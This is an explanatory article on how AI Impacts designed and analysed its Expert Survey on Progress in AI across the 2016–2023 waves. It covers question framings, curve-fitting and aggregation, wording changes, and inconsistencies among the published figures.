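# How AI Impacts designed its Expert Survey on Progress in AI and kept its waves comparable

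## The survey series and its public record

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a repeated questionnaire for researchers who publish on artificial intelligence. Respondents estimate when AI systems will be able to do certain things, from folding laundry to every human job, and how good or bad the long-run results will be for humanity. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run four waves of the survey with various collaborators, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Most of the questions have stayed the same since 2016 so that readers can see whether opinion in the field has changed. How much of a difference between two waves reflects a change of opinion depends on design details that are not apparent from the headline forecast dates.

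### Who built it, and why

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the 2016 wave with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The team reused the form of a question from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom but tightened the definition of the event, partly because they feared that earlier respondents had pictured a fairly low level of performance. Earlier surveys of experts on human-level AI had produced median dates between 2035 and 2050, while the median for the most similar question in 2016 was 2057. Because the definition had changed too, nobody can say how much of that gap was a change of opinion, so for comparison the series starts in 2016.

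The survey's documents give two reasons for conducting it. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers are well placed to make educated guesses because they know the technology and how it has progressed, though they are not trained forecasters and their guesses are not a reliable guide to the truth. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), a post on methodology, Grace adds that people used to assume nobody working in AI worried that it might threaten human existence. A survey can refute that assumption even if its forecasts prove inaccurate. For this second purpose, a broad and clearly defined population matters more than respondents' forecasting skill.

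Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun ran the second wave in 2022, six years after the first. They made it "as similar to the 2016 one as practical", as Grace wrote in an announcement that Stein-Perlman (2022) reposted in *2022 AI expert survey results*. Julia Fabienne Sandkühler, Harlan Stewart, Stephen Thomas and Jan Brauner joined the team for the third wave, which followed fourteen months later. Grace has led all four waves.

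| Wave | Dates | Venues | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | about 350 |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 |
| 2024 | 2024 | not published | not published |

The venues are where the invited researchers had recently published. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the leading machine-learning conferences, AAAI and IJCAI are conferences that cover a wider range of AI topics, and JMLR is a journal. The 2016 count is approximate. It is the sum of 259 responses to one question about general human-level performance and 97 responses to its alternative, because each person received only one of the two.

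### Milestones, HLMI and FAOL

A milestone is any AI achievement whose date respondents forecast. The smallest milestones are single tasks, such as assembling a LEGO set from its instructions or writing a song good enough for the US Top 40. The 2023 wave had 39 of these. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a system to do it in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to. Four larger milestones cover the occupations of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, and the two largest describe machines that can do everything.

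High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once "unaided machines" can do any task to a higher standard than people and at a lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when "machines could be built" to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both definitions, respondents are asked to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether automation is feasible, not whether it will be adopted.

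Respondents forecast FAOL much later than HLMI, although the two events look nearly the same. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation could be left over, so HLMI should come no earlier than FAOL. In 2023 the aggregate forecast, which is the average of probability curves fitted to each person's answers, reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2047 and of FAOL in 2116. The gap has exceeded sixty years in every published wave. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They point out that only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that people reach the FAOL question after forecasting the automation of several particular jobs, including one they name themselves as likely to be among the last. Either difference might affect the answers. Comparisons between waves need to use the same measure throughout, because the gap between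 HLMI and FAOL is large enough to hide any real change in opinion.

### One respondent's path through the questionnaire

The full questionnaire is far too long for one person, so AI Impacts gives each respondent a random selection of the questions. It estimated that the median time to complete the survey in 2023 was 16 minutes.

After an introduction, the survey software randomly selects each next question or group of questions. One random choice determines whether respondents estimate probabilities for given years or years for given probabilities when answering questions about dates. This format stays the same throughout the survey to avoid confusion. Another random choice determines whether they are asked about HLMI or FAOL. Each respondent is also asked about four of the 39 tasks, and everyone is asked how good or bad the long-run impact of HLMI would be. Near the end, respondents get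 one of three versions of a question about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The last page covers demographics.

Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents, so a low answer count does not by itself mean that people refused to answer. For example, a task question gets about 250 answers in a survey of 2,778 people. Each person receives four of the 39 tasks, so a task reaches about 285 people. The count then falls because some of them leave the survey early and the analysts discard some answers as incomplete or logically impossible. The same holds for the extinction questions. The version with a limit of 100 years drew answers from 655 people, under a quarter of respondents, but the three versions together drew 2,637 answers, or 95%.

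Direct figures on skipping support the same conclusion. In 2023, an average of 96% of the people shown an ordinary question answered it. 90% answered even the most skipped question, which asked when the job of AI researcher would become automatable, and 95% of respondents reached the end of the survey. In 2022, only 536 of 738 (73%) finished, so the defence is stronger for the 2023 survey.

Random assignment does not bias the answers, because the people who receive each question are a random sample of all participants, but it makes the answers less precise because fewer people answer each question. The FAOL date is based on 97 responses in 2016, 202 in 2022 and 774 in 2023, compared with 259, 461 and 1,714 for HLMI. A change in the FAOL date since 2016 therefore deserves considerably less confidence than the same change in the HLMI date.

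In 2022, people who had already taken the 2016 survey or a related one from 2019 were an exception to the random draw. They received the same questions as before, plus a few more. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the aim was a "matched panel" that would compare the same researchers' answers over time. That would be the cleanest comparison available, but the 2022 page contains no separate results for the panel.

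### What two waves must have in common

If one wave yields the year 2060 and the next yields 2047, researchers may have changed their minds by thirteen years, or a change in the survey could have produced the difference. A reader can't tell which from the two dates alone. The difference reflects a change of opinion only if the waves match in how they ask for a date, how they word the question, who answers, and how the analysis turns the answers into one number.

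People forecast later dates when asked how likely something is by a given year than when asked in what year it will reach a given probability. In 2023, the forecast for HLMI reached 50% in 34 years under the first method and in 17 under the second. Switching methods between waves could therefore create an apparent shift larger than the thirteen-year shift being measured.

Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up to ESPAI in 2019, but they reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI, so AI Impacts judges much of that data not directly comparable with its own. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2% in the 2019 survey and 5% in both the 2016 and 2022 waves. Because the questions were similar but not identical, these figures do not show that concern fell and then recovered.

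The mix of respondents affects the overall forecast because subgroups disagree, sometimes by decades. In 2016, the aggregate forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 30 years away among respondents who had studied in Asia and 74 years away among those who had studied in North America. A wave with more respondents from one group would shift the overall date even if no one had changed their mind.

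Analysis is the easiest of the four to overlook because it happens after the answers are in. The 2016 survey gives 2057 for HLMI if one takes the plain median of the answers from people who named years for set probabilities, and 2061 if one fits curves to everybody's answers and averages them. AI Impacts has published a report on such choices, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). A mismatch in analysis, unlike one in the other three, can be repaired later if the original answers are public.

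### The documents, and where they disagree

Most of the survey materials are public. AI Impacts keeps a wiki page for each of the three published waves, with the questionnaire, and links to anonymized responses for 2022 and 2023. The journal article *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* covers the 2016 wave. A 2025 paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues covers 2022 and 2023 together. It follows a 2024 preprint of the same title by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, which covers the 2023 wave. The team registered the 2023 survey and its analysis in advance.

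The 2022 wave has the thinnest documentation of the three. Its wiki page describes a list of changes from the 2016 questions as "forthcoming", and its printed questionnaire is an export from the survey software that does not preserve page breaks or the routes respondents took. Readers therefore cannot tell what a given respondent saw before a given question, which matters because earlier questions may influence later answers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) does link to a list of differences between the surveys. In the methodology post of 31 October 2025, Grace concedes that the 2022 write-up was terse and that this may have contributed to misunderstandings. The post includes a map of the routes through the 2023 questionnaire. Grace runs the survey and is defending it in the post, but the post's figures on skipping and completion agree with the journal paper.

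Any number taken from one of these documents should be checked against another. The clearest example is a 2023 question on whether users in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. The wiki page lists the shares for the five answers as 5%, 35%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which add up to only 80%. The journal paper gives 26% for the first answer, "very unlikely", which brings the total to 101%, a difference that rounding can explain. The share of respondents who were doubtful is therefore 61%, not the 40% that the wiki figures imply. The paper also has an error in the same passage. It gives "even odds" as 20%, where the wiki correctly has 40–60%.

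The reported forecast dates also vary. The paper gives the 2016 forecast for FAOL as 2136 in the body and 2138 in an appendix table. For the 2022 HLMI forecast, the wiki gives 2059 and the paper gives 2060, although the paper also describes that forecast as 37 years, which is 2059 when counted from 2022. The much-quoted thirteen-year drop between 2022 and 2023 could therefore be twelve years. These discrepancies are small compared with the changes in the forecasts, but they could confuse someone trying to reproduce a result.

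AI Impacts describes the HLMI forecast as about eight years shorter in 2022 than in 2016, while Grace and colleagues report that it moved by one year. These figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. The AI Impacts wiki compares waiting times, which fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, while the paper compares calendar dates, which moved from 2061 to 2060. If respondents had kept the same date in both surveys, the waiting time would still have fallen by six years.

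Other errors would mislead only a close reader. An appendix chart in the paper labels the answer "quite likely" as "0–20%" on a question about runaway technological progress, reversing the questionnaire's scale. Two passages on data cleaning give different counts, 206 and 196, of the people whose 2023 answers included probabilities that fell over time. The 2023 wiki page describes recruitment from "twice as many conferences" as in 2022, although the number of venues rose from two to six.

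The 2024 wave has no such record yet. On 30 July 2025, Grace replied to a forum question from AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, saying she expected the results to be out soon. Three months later, the methodology post still listed them as "coming soon". AI Impacts appears to have released nothing from that wave by early December 2026, and there is no sign of a later wave. Comparisons within the series therefore rest on three waves, two of them only fourteen months apart.

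## Asking for a date in two ways and combining the answers

AI Impacts asks for every date in one of two forms. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents are given a probability and estimate the number of years. The HLMI question in the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022) begins "How many years until you expect: a 10% probability of HLMI existing?" and continues with 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, respondents estimate the probability for a given number of years. This version begins "How likely is it that HLMI exists: in 10 years?" and continues with 20 and 40 years (for other milestones, the last horizon is 50 years). Both versions define HLMI the same way.

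### Why there are two framings

A person with consistent beliefs about HLMI has, in effect, a curve in mind (a cumulative distribution function) that gives the probability that HLMI will exist by each future year. Each framing collects three points on that curve, so the two are logically equivalent. Anyone who answers "20 years" to the 50% question should answer "50%" to the 20-year question.

The two ways of asking produced different answers. In Adamczewski's tabulation of the unprocessed 2023 data, respondents asked how many years it would take for the probability to reach 50% gave a median of 20 years. Those asked for the probability within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only at the 40-year horizon. Respondents were assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups should hold much the same views on average, and the difference must come almost entirely from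 the form of the question.

The designers expected a difference between the answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) explains that recent surveys of HLMI timelines had used fixed probabilities, while psychologists who study forecasting had used fixed years. The psychologists had already found that the two methods give different answers, but there was no clear guidance on which was more accurate, so the team used both and averaged over them.

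The framing effect appeared in the 2016 pilot studies and in every 2016 question about a date. In a regression on the 2016 HLMI forecasts that controlled for region, gender, seniority and citations, waiting times were about 29% shorter under the fixed-probabilities framing. This result was only just significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.044). The effect had the same direction in 2022 and 2023, and in 2023 it accounts for the gap between the 17-year and 34-year forecasts for HLMI.

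The two ways of asking also produce different answers about nearer, more clearly defined events. For the job of retail salesperson, people asked for the probability by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among those asked for the year when the probability would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

A single framing would be enough to compare waves, as long as it never changed. Adding a second framing halves the number of people who answer each version of a question, but it lets readers see how much a date depends on wording and lets the analysts check whether a change between waves appears within a single framing. Keeping the fixed-probabilities version also preserves a weak link to surveys from before 2016.

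Grace and colleagues split respondents evenly between the two framings. Each person keeps the same framing throughout, so the survey can measure the framing effect only by comparing the two groups.

### Years from now and calendar years

Both framings count years from the time of the survey, so "in 10 years" meant 2026 in the 2016 survey, 2032 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. A researcher whose expected date for HLMI never changed would, in each later wave, give a higher probability that it would arrive within 10 years.

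Fixed-probabilities answers can be compared across waves by adding the year of the survey. That does not work for fixed-years answers, because no one in 2016 gave a probability for 2032. To compare the waves, an analyst has to estimate what those respondents would have said about 2032, which requires a complete curve for each person. Curves also make it possible to pool the two framings, because they can be averaged whatever questions produced them, while answers like "20 years" and "30%" cannot be sensibly averaged.

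### From three answers to an aggregate forecast

The published method has stayed the same since 2016:

1. Take one respondent's three pairs of year and probability.
2. Fit a gamma distribution to them. This is a standard family of curves for waiting times, with two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. The probability density at t years is proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ). The software chooses k and θ by least squares, which means making the sum of the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the curve as small as possible.
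3. Do the same for everyone who answered the question. Then, for each future year, take the plain average of all the probabilities that the individual curves give for that year.
4. Find the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

The analysts average probabilities because a few extreme answers would dominate an average of years. Some respondents write "never", which the 2023 analysis converts to 100 million years. With those answers included, the mean response to the 90% question for HLMI is about 457,000 years. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so no single respondent can move the averaged curve by much.

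In a simplified example of this averaging, one exponential curve (a gamma curve with shape 1) represents all the fixed-probabilities respondents and another represents all the fixed-years respondents. Their medians are 17 and 34 years, respectively. A curve with median m reaches a probability of 1 − 2^(−t/m) after t years.

With equal weights, the average of the two curves reaches 50% after about 23.6 years, when the earlier curve is at 61.8% and the later one is at 38.2%. This result is close to the 24 years that Grace and colleagues report for 2023, and a little earlier than 25.5 years, the midpoint between 17 and 34.

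Now suppose that 60% of the respondents had received the fixed-probabilities framing and 40% the fixed-years framing. The average would then reach 50% after about 22.0 years. The forecast would have moved 1.6 years closer even though nobody had changed their mind. So the mix of framings has to stay the same from wave to wave.

Random assignment mostly keeps the two groups balanced, but skipped questions and discarded answers can still leave one larger than the other. In 2023 the HLMI forecast drew on 875 people who were given fixed probabilities and 837 who were given fixed years, a split of 51 to 49. In the simplified example, an imbalance of that size shifts the date by about two months.

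Weighting the two framings equally is a convention. If neither is known to be better, nothing makes equal weights correct, and the 2047 date depends partly on that choice. A constant two-to-one weighting would have given a different date and could have tracked changes equally well. Adamczewski notes that a purist might go further and say that expert opinion on these dates is undefined or unstable. He still favours combining the framings because readers need a usable result.

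### Cleaning the answers

Before fitting any curves, the analysts corrected or removed faulty answers. In both 2022 and 2023 they removed stray text such as percent signs. When a respondent typed a calendar year instead of a number of years, the analysts subtracted the survey year, so "2033" became 10 in the 2023 data. They discarded incomplete answers and those in which the probability of a milestone fell over time.

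Another rule applies only to the fixed-years framing. Some people seem to have read the three probabilities as shares of a total and made them add up to 100%. A valid answer can also add up to 100% by chance, so the analysts removed these answers only when the person had given falling probabilities elsewhere in the survey.

For questions about dates, Grace and colleagues list removals totaling 219 of 5,218 answers in 2022 (4%) and 1,356 of 17,793 in 2023 (8%). The increase would affect the comparison if people who make such mistakes also hold unusual views about AI, but the share of answers removed is small in both waves.

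In 2022 the analysts replaced answers of "never" with the highest number of years that any other respondent had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years. This change probably matters little, because a curve that stays near zero for the next thousand years adds almost nothing to the average for 2060, however much longer it stays there. Grace and colleagues report that the exact value had little effect on the 2023 results.

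Data processing can still move a headline date slightly. The 2022 survey has two published HLMI forecasts, 2059 and 2060. In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues attribute the difference to small code changes and better data cleaning. A one-year change, such as the one in the HLMI forecast between 2016 and 2022, is therefore no larger than the effect of processing.

### The forecasts in three waves

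| Aggregate forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 2138 in the last row is 2016 plus the 122 years given in the text of the 2016 paper. The abstract rounds the 122 to 120, which is probably where the alternative figure of 2136 comes from.

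Between 2016 and 2023, the 50% dates for both HLMI and FAOL moved earlier, while the 10% dates moved slightly later. Some of this delay is expected. Someone who in 2016 gave HLMI a small chance of arriving by 2022 had to move that probability to later years when it didn't arrive. This affects the 50% date less, because only a small part of the original probability lay in the years that have passed.

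The 50% year for FAOL moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in the fourteen months to 2023. These swings are much larger than those for HLMI and are based on far fewer answers. FAOL dates also lie on a flat part of the probability curve, in most cases more than a century out, where a small change in probability moves the 50% year by many years.

The HLMI forecast fell between 2022 and 2023, and no change in the mix of framings in 2023 could have kept it at its 2022 level. Any mixture of the 2023 curves reaches 50% between 17 and 34 years. Grace and colleagues point out that even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years under the fixed-years framing, is shorter than the 37 years that both framings together produced in 2022. The margin is narrow, however, at 2057 against 2059 or 2060 in calendar years, and the comparison does not account for sampling error.

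The stronger evidence comes from comparing the two waves within one framing. Grace and colleagues compared answers to the 50% question only among people who had the fixed-probabilities version. They used Yuen's test, which compares averages after dropping a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers, so that the "never" responses cannot dominate. They combined it with bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.

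The trimmed average waiting time fell by 12.5 years for HLMI (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4) and by 37.5 years for FAOL (13 to 62). This test uses neither the gamma curves nor the mix of framings, so a fault in either could not have produced the result. About one year of each fall is the time that passed between the waves, but subtracting it still leaves the HLMI interval well above zero.

The evidence for narrower milestones is weaker. The same test found a significant change for seven of the 32 tasks that appeared in both waves, all towards earlier dates. With 32 tests, one or two significant results would be expected by chance. Each task also has far fewer answers than HLMI, so the test would miss many real shifts of a year or two.

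These published tests suggest that opinion about HLMI among respondents changed between the 2022 and 2023 waves, although AI Impacts also widened the list of venues in 2023. There is no equivalent test for the change from 2016 to 2022.

### What happens if the analysis changes

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers in 2024 to see how much the dates depended on the method. He first objected to the gamma distribution because it has only two adjustable numbers. It generally can't pass through all three of a respondent's points, so the fitted curve often misses at least one of them.

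Least squares makes this worse because it gives a gap of five percentage points near 99% the same weight as one near 50%. When a gamma curve cannot fit all three points, the method tends to match two and miss the third, which is always at the 10% or 90% end. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

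Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass exactly through all three points, and the aggregate forecast barely changed. Most of the original fits had been acceptable, though he says he does not fully understand why the poor ones had so little effect. This is reassuring for comparisons between waves, because fitting gamma curves is the least defensible step in the method and it has little effect on the aggregate forecast.

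The choice of average matters more. Adamczewski took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. The median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it, so it gives a more confident forecast, with the probability concentrated in fewer years. The two differ most for FAOL. By 2100 the respondents' curves form one cluster near 0% and another near 100%, and the mean falls between them, where few individual curves lie. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and calls the mean a reasonable option.

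He also combined the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast, weighting them equally. He argues that readers who see two dates for nearly the same event tend to pick one. Of the seven academic works he found that cited either result from the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the later FAOL date.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
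|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL row comes from Adamczewski's own recalculation, which gives a 50% date of 2110 where the published figure is 2116.

The same answers thus give a headline date of 2073 instead of 2047. Nearly all of this 26-year difference comes from combining the two questions. When Adamczewski applied his curves and his median to HLMI and FAOL separately, the 50% years were very close to the original ones. Using the median instead of the mean mainly affects the ends of the forecast. The original method reaches an 80% chance of FAOL only in 2843, because a minority of respondents who think it very unlikely for centuries lower the mean probability.

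AI Impacts plans to use Adamczewski's code for future waves. If it also adopts his preferred settings, the next headline date will not be comparable with the published 2047 or 2060 unless the earlier answers are recalculated in the same way. A reader who compared 2073 with 2060 would conclude that researchers had come to expect a later date since 2022, when dates calculated by the same method moved earlier.

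## Which questions were kept, edited or added

AI Impacts repeats its old questions almost word for word and adds new ones alongside them, because replacements would have no 2016 answers to compare with. In the AI Impacts methodology post, Grace lists two kinds of exception: minor edits to task descriptions that had become inaccurate, and added questions.

The printed questionnaires mostly support this. The definitions of HLMI and FAOL are word for word the same in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* and the 2022 version, as are the list of occupations, the question about how good or bad HLMI would be, and the passage in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that advanced AI might be dangerous. The 32 tasks are the same apart from some background notes. The 2022 version adds two questions about extinction and one about the region where respondents took their first degree.

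### A mistake kept on purpose

In the fixed-years framing, the last horizon is 40 years for HLMI but 50 for every other milestone. Grace and colleagues say that the 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey and that they kept it for consistency. The 40-year horizon already appears in the 2016 printout.

Correcting the mistake would have damaged the comparison between waves. A list of horizons may suggest to respondents what range of dates is reasonable, and each person's curve is based on only three points, one of which comes from the last horizon. If AI Impacts had changed the last horizon from 40 to 50 years in 2022, nobody could have separated the effect of the new horizon from a change of opinion. Leaving the mistake in place weakens comparisons between HLMI and FAOL within a wave, because people in the fixed-years framing forecast the two over different horizons.

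### Wording that had gone out of date

AI Impacts updated at least three passages between 2016 and 2022.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Beating professional testers at all Atari games | Some games "have posed problems for deep Q-networks" | Some games "initially posed problems for deep Q-networks" |
| Learning to sort long lists | "Neural Turing Machines have not been able to do this" | "the original Neural Turing Machines could not do this" |
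| How much cheaper hardware has sped up AI | Costs fell by a factor of 20 "over the last 10 years" | Costs fell by a factor of 20 "over the last n years" |

Deep Q-networks and neural Turing machines are neural-network designs from the 2010s. The edits that mention them change only a background note, and the achievement stays the same. The word "initially" in the note seems unlikely to affect the answers much, though someone might take it as a hint that the difficulty is over.

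Replacing "10" with "n" in the hardware question changes its meaning. Respondents estimate how much less progress AI would have made if hardware costs had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20. With "n", they have to supply the period themselves, while the four neighbouring questions all concern the past decade, so the 2016 answers are not strictly comparable with the later ones. Grace and colleagues say they meant the phrasing to match previous surveys, but the "n" matches only the 2022 wave.

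Other time-bound words stayed the same. In 2023 the note on recognising an object from a single image still described what deep networks "currently" need. One mathematics task is to prove theorems publishable in top journals "today", which meant 2016 in one wave and 2023 in another, so repeating the exact wording can slightly change the target.

The same problem affects a question about AI safety research (research mainly aimed at reducing the risks of AI). Respondents say how much society should prioritise it compared with now. The share who wanted more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022. If society raised its priority over those six years, someone whose preferred level stayed the same would have become less likely to answer "more", and the rise would understate the change in opinion.

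### Tasks that machines may already have done

AI Impacts kept every 2016 task in the later waves, whether or not the team thought AI had already achieved it. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) say they left the task of winning the World Series of Poker out of the 2019 follow-up survey because a program called Pluribus had beaten top players earlier that year. They also count the Atari task as achieved in March 2020. ESPAI respondents still received both tasks in 2022 and 2023.

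When the survey asks for a forecast of something AI has already done, some respondents may not know about the result. Others may know about it but think it doesn't meet the description, for instance because beating top players at one form of poker is not the same as winning that tournament. Those who accept that the task is done can only answer "0 years" or "100%". The aggregate forecast combines all these answers, so it partly measures what researchers know about their field and how strictly they read the task.

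Tasks that AI has already achieved also distort comparisons between waves by shifting forecasts toward later dates. An answer of "0 years" means 2022 in one wave and 2023 in the next, so the date moves a year later even if nobody has changed their mind. The distortion is larger when the waves are further apart. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2016 respondents gave AI an even chance of winning at poker by the middle of 2021, which is earlier than any forecast made in 2022 or 2023 could be.

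Even so, there is a good reason to keep these tasks. To drop them, the designers would have to decide which tasks AI had achieved, and their judgments would then change the set from wave to wave.

### How the task forecasts moved

From 2022 to 2023, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of 1.0 year earlier. If each task were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of a general shift. Grace and colleagues report a standard error of 0.18 years for the average, but their standard deviation of 2.0 across 32 tasks implies about 0.35. The average is still well away from zero with this larger error, although the tasks are not fully independent because the same people answered several of them.

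Among the tasks, the forecast date for writing a New York Times bestseller changed most clearly, moving about six years earlier for respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing. The shifts varied more among occupations. In the same test, the date for automating AI researchers moved about 22 years earlier, while the date for truck drivers hardly moved.

Grace and colleagues report that, compared with 2016, forecasts had instead moved later for 15 of "the 18 tasks asked in 2016" and earlier for 3. Forecasts had also moved later for three of the four occupations, the exception being AI researcher. However, the 2016 questionnaire contains 32 tasks, and AI Impacts repeated all of them. Grace and colleagues do not explain why they compare only 18. Zhang and colleagues also carried 18 of the 2016 tasks into their survey, which may be where the number comes from.

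If the missing 14 tasks had all moved earlier, the full count would be 17 earlier and 15 later. Some of the 15 may also have moved later only because their 2016 dates had already passed. The figure is therefore poor evidence that researchers became more cautious about AI after 2016.

### Why respondents date FAOL so much later than HLMI

In the 2016 survey, the 50% date for FAOL was 77 years later than the date for HLMI. The gap was 104 years in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Yet machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, and the FAOL wording favours an earlier date because it requires only that such machines "could be built".

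Some answers besides FAOL are just as hard to reconcile with the HLMI date. In 2023, the forecast probability of HLMI reached 50% at 24 years. In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues give 27 years for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, even though HLMI includes that task. The dates for the jobs of surgeon and AI researcher were later still. People seem to name earlier dates for "every task" in the abstract than for some of the hard tasks and jobs it includes.

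This fits a framing effect, in which the two questions describe the same event but lead respondents to think of different things. The order of the questions could produce this effect, because respondents forecast FAOL only after estimating dates for several jobs, including one they expect to be among the last automated. Between 2022 and 2023, in the fixed-probabilities framing, the average for the self-chosen last job fell by about 32 years and the average for FAOL by about 38. Both may have fallen because respondents base the FAOL date on the job they have just considered. But anyone who thought FAOL had come closer would probably have moved both dates anyway.

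Question order cannot easily explain why the forecast dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers are later than those for HLMI, since these occupations appear at the start of the block. If order does matter, thinking about any particular job must be enough to make respondents give later dates.

Only the HLMI question rules out a major disruption to science, so people who expect a war or a collapse could reasonably give FAOL a later date. This is unlikely to explain most of the gap. In Adamczewski's recalculation, FAOL reaches a 20% chance only in 2051, when HLMI has already passed 50%. If the two were the same event, respondents would have to put the chance of a major disruption by mid-century at 60% or more.

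Respondents may also see a real difference between tasks and occupations. Some interviews from question testing suggested that people might picture physical work when they think of an occupation but not a task. Other respondents might take "full automation" to mean that employers have adopted the machines, although the instructions say to ignore adoption. In either case, respondents are predicting the dates of two different events, and part of the gap reflects what they really expect.

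AI Impacts could separate these explanations by giving random groups the FAOL question without the earlier job questions, or with the assumption about disruption added. Rewriting the question for everyone would end the series. As long as both questions stay the same, the answers to each can be compared with those from earlier waves, even though nobody can explain the gap between the two sets of answers.

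### New tasks and a new example

In 2023 AI Impacts added seven tasks:

- solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics
- install the electrical wiring in a new house
- fine-tune an open-source language model
- find and patch a security flaw in widely used software
- replicate a machine-learning paper
- carry out a machine-learning study and write it up
- build a website that takes payments

The descriptions of all seven new tasks require the system to finish without more human input. Four of the seven were among the six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years. An average over all 39 tasks would therefore give a later date than an average over the old 32, so comparisons with 2022 have to leave out the new ones. The additions also made estimates for the old tasks somewhat less precise, because each person still receives four tasks and the share who see any given one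 fell from 12.5% to about 10%.

AI Impacts changed the question about AI safety research more carefully, by testing the new wording against the old. Since 2016 the question had listed four examples of such research, including work on long-term existential risks. In 2023, half of the people who received it saw a fifth example, about finding and reducing bias in AI models, while the other half saw the original list. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' answers (p = .564) and combined them, for a total of 1,329.

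The estimated effect of the new example was 0.03 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. The sample was large enough to show that any effect is small, since an approximate 95% interval extends to no more than about 0.14 in either direction. AI Impacts could therefore drop the old version in a later wave with little damage to the series.

### The extinction questions

In 2016 the survey mentioned extinction only as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome of HLMI. The 2022 wave added two direct questions. In one, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The other specifies human inability to control AI systems as the cause. The 2023 wave added a third question, which limits the first to the next 100 years.

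| Version | 2022 mean | 2022 median | 2023 mean | 2023 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 5% |
| Loss of control | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 10% |
| Within 100 years | – | – | 14.4% | 5% |

Extinction through loss of control is one way for AI to cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet it received higher estimates in both waves. In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. Naming a cause apparently makes the outcome seem more likely. The mean was 1.8 points lower with the 100-year limit, which could be chance. A reader who compared the loss-of-control version from one wave with the general version from another could mistake the effect of naming a cause for a change of opinion.

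New questions can also change the answers to old ones if respondents see them first. The 2022 extinction questions came near the end of the survey, so they could affect little besides the demographic questions. But in 2023, half of the respondents rated a new list of worrying scenarios, such as misinformation and inequality, before answering the old question about the long-run impact of HLMI. The mean probability they and the other respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome on that question fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the means for the two repeated extinction questions hardly changed.

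The new list might have contributed to the fall, perhaps by drawing people's attention to lesser harms. AI Impacts randomly chose who saw it, so comparing the half who saw it with the half who didn't could test this, but Grace and colleagues do not report that comparison.

### Whether 5% means 5%

A more basic objection is that the answer format may affect the estimates. In a 2023 study, Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. One group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those given in the ordinary percentage format. If AI researchers react similarly, a median of 5% may depend more on the percentage format than on what they believe.

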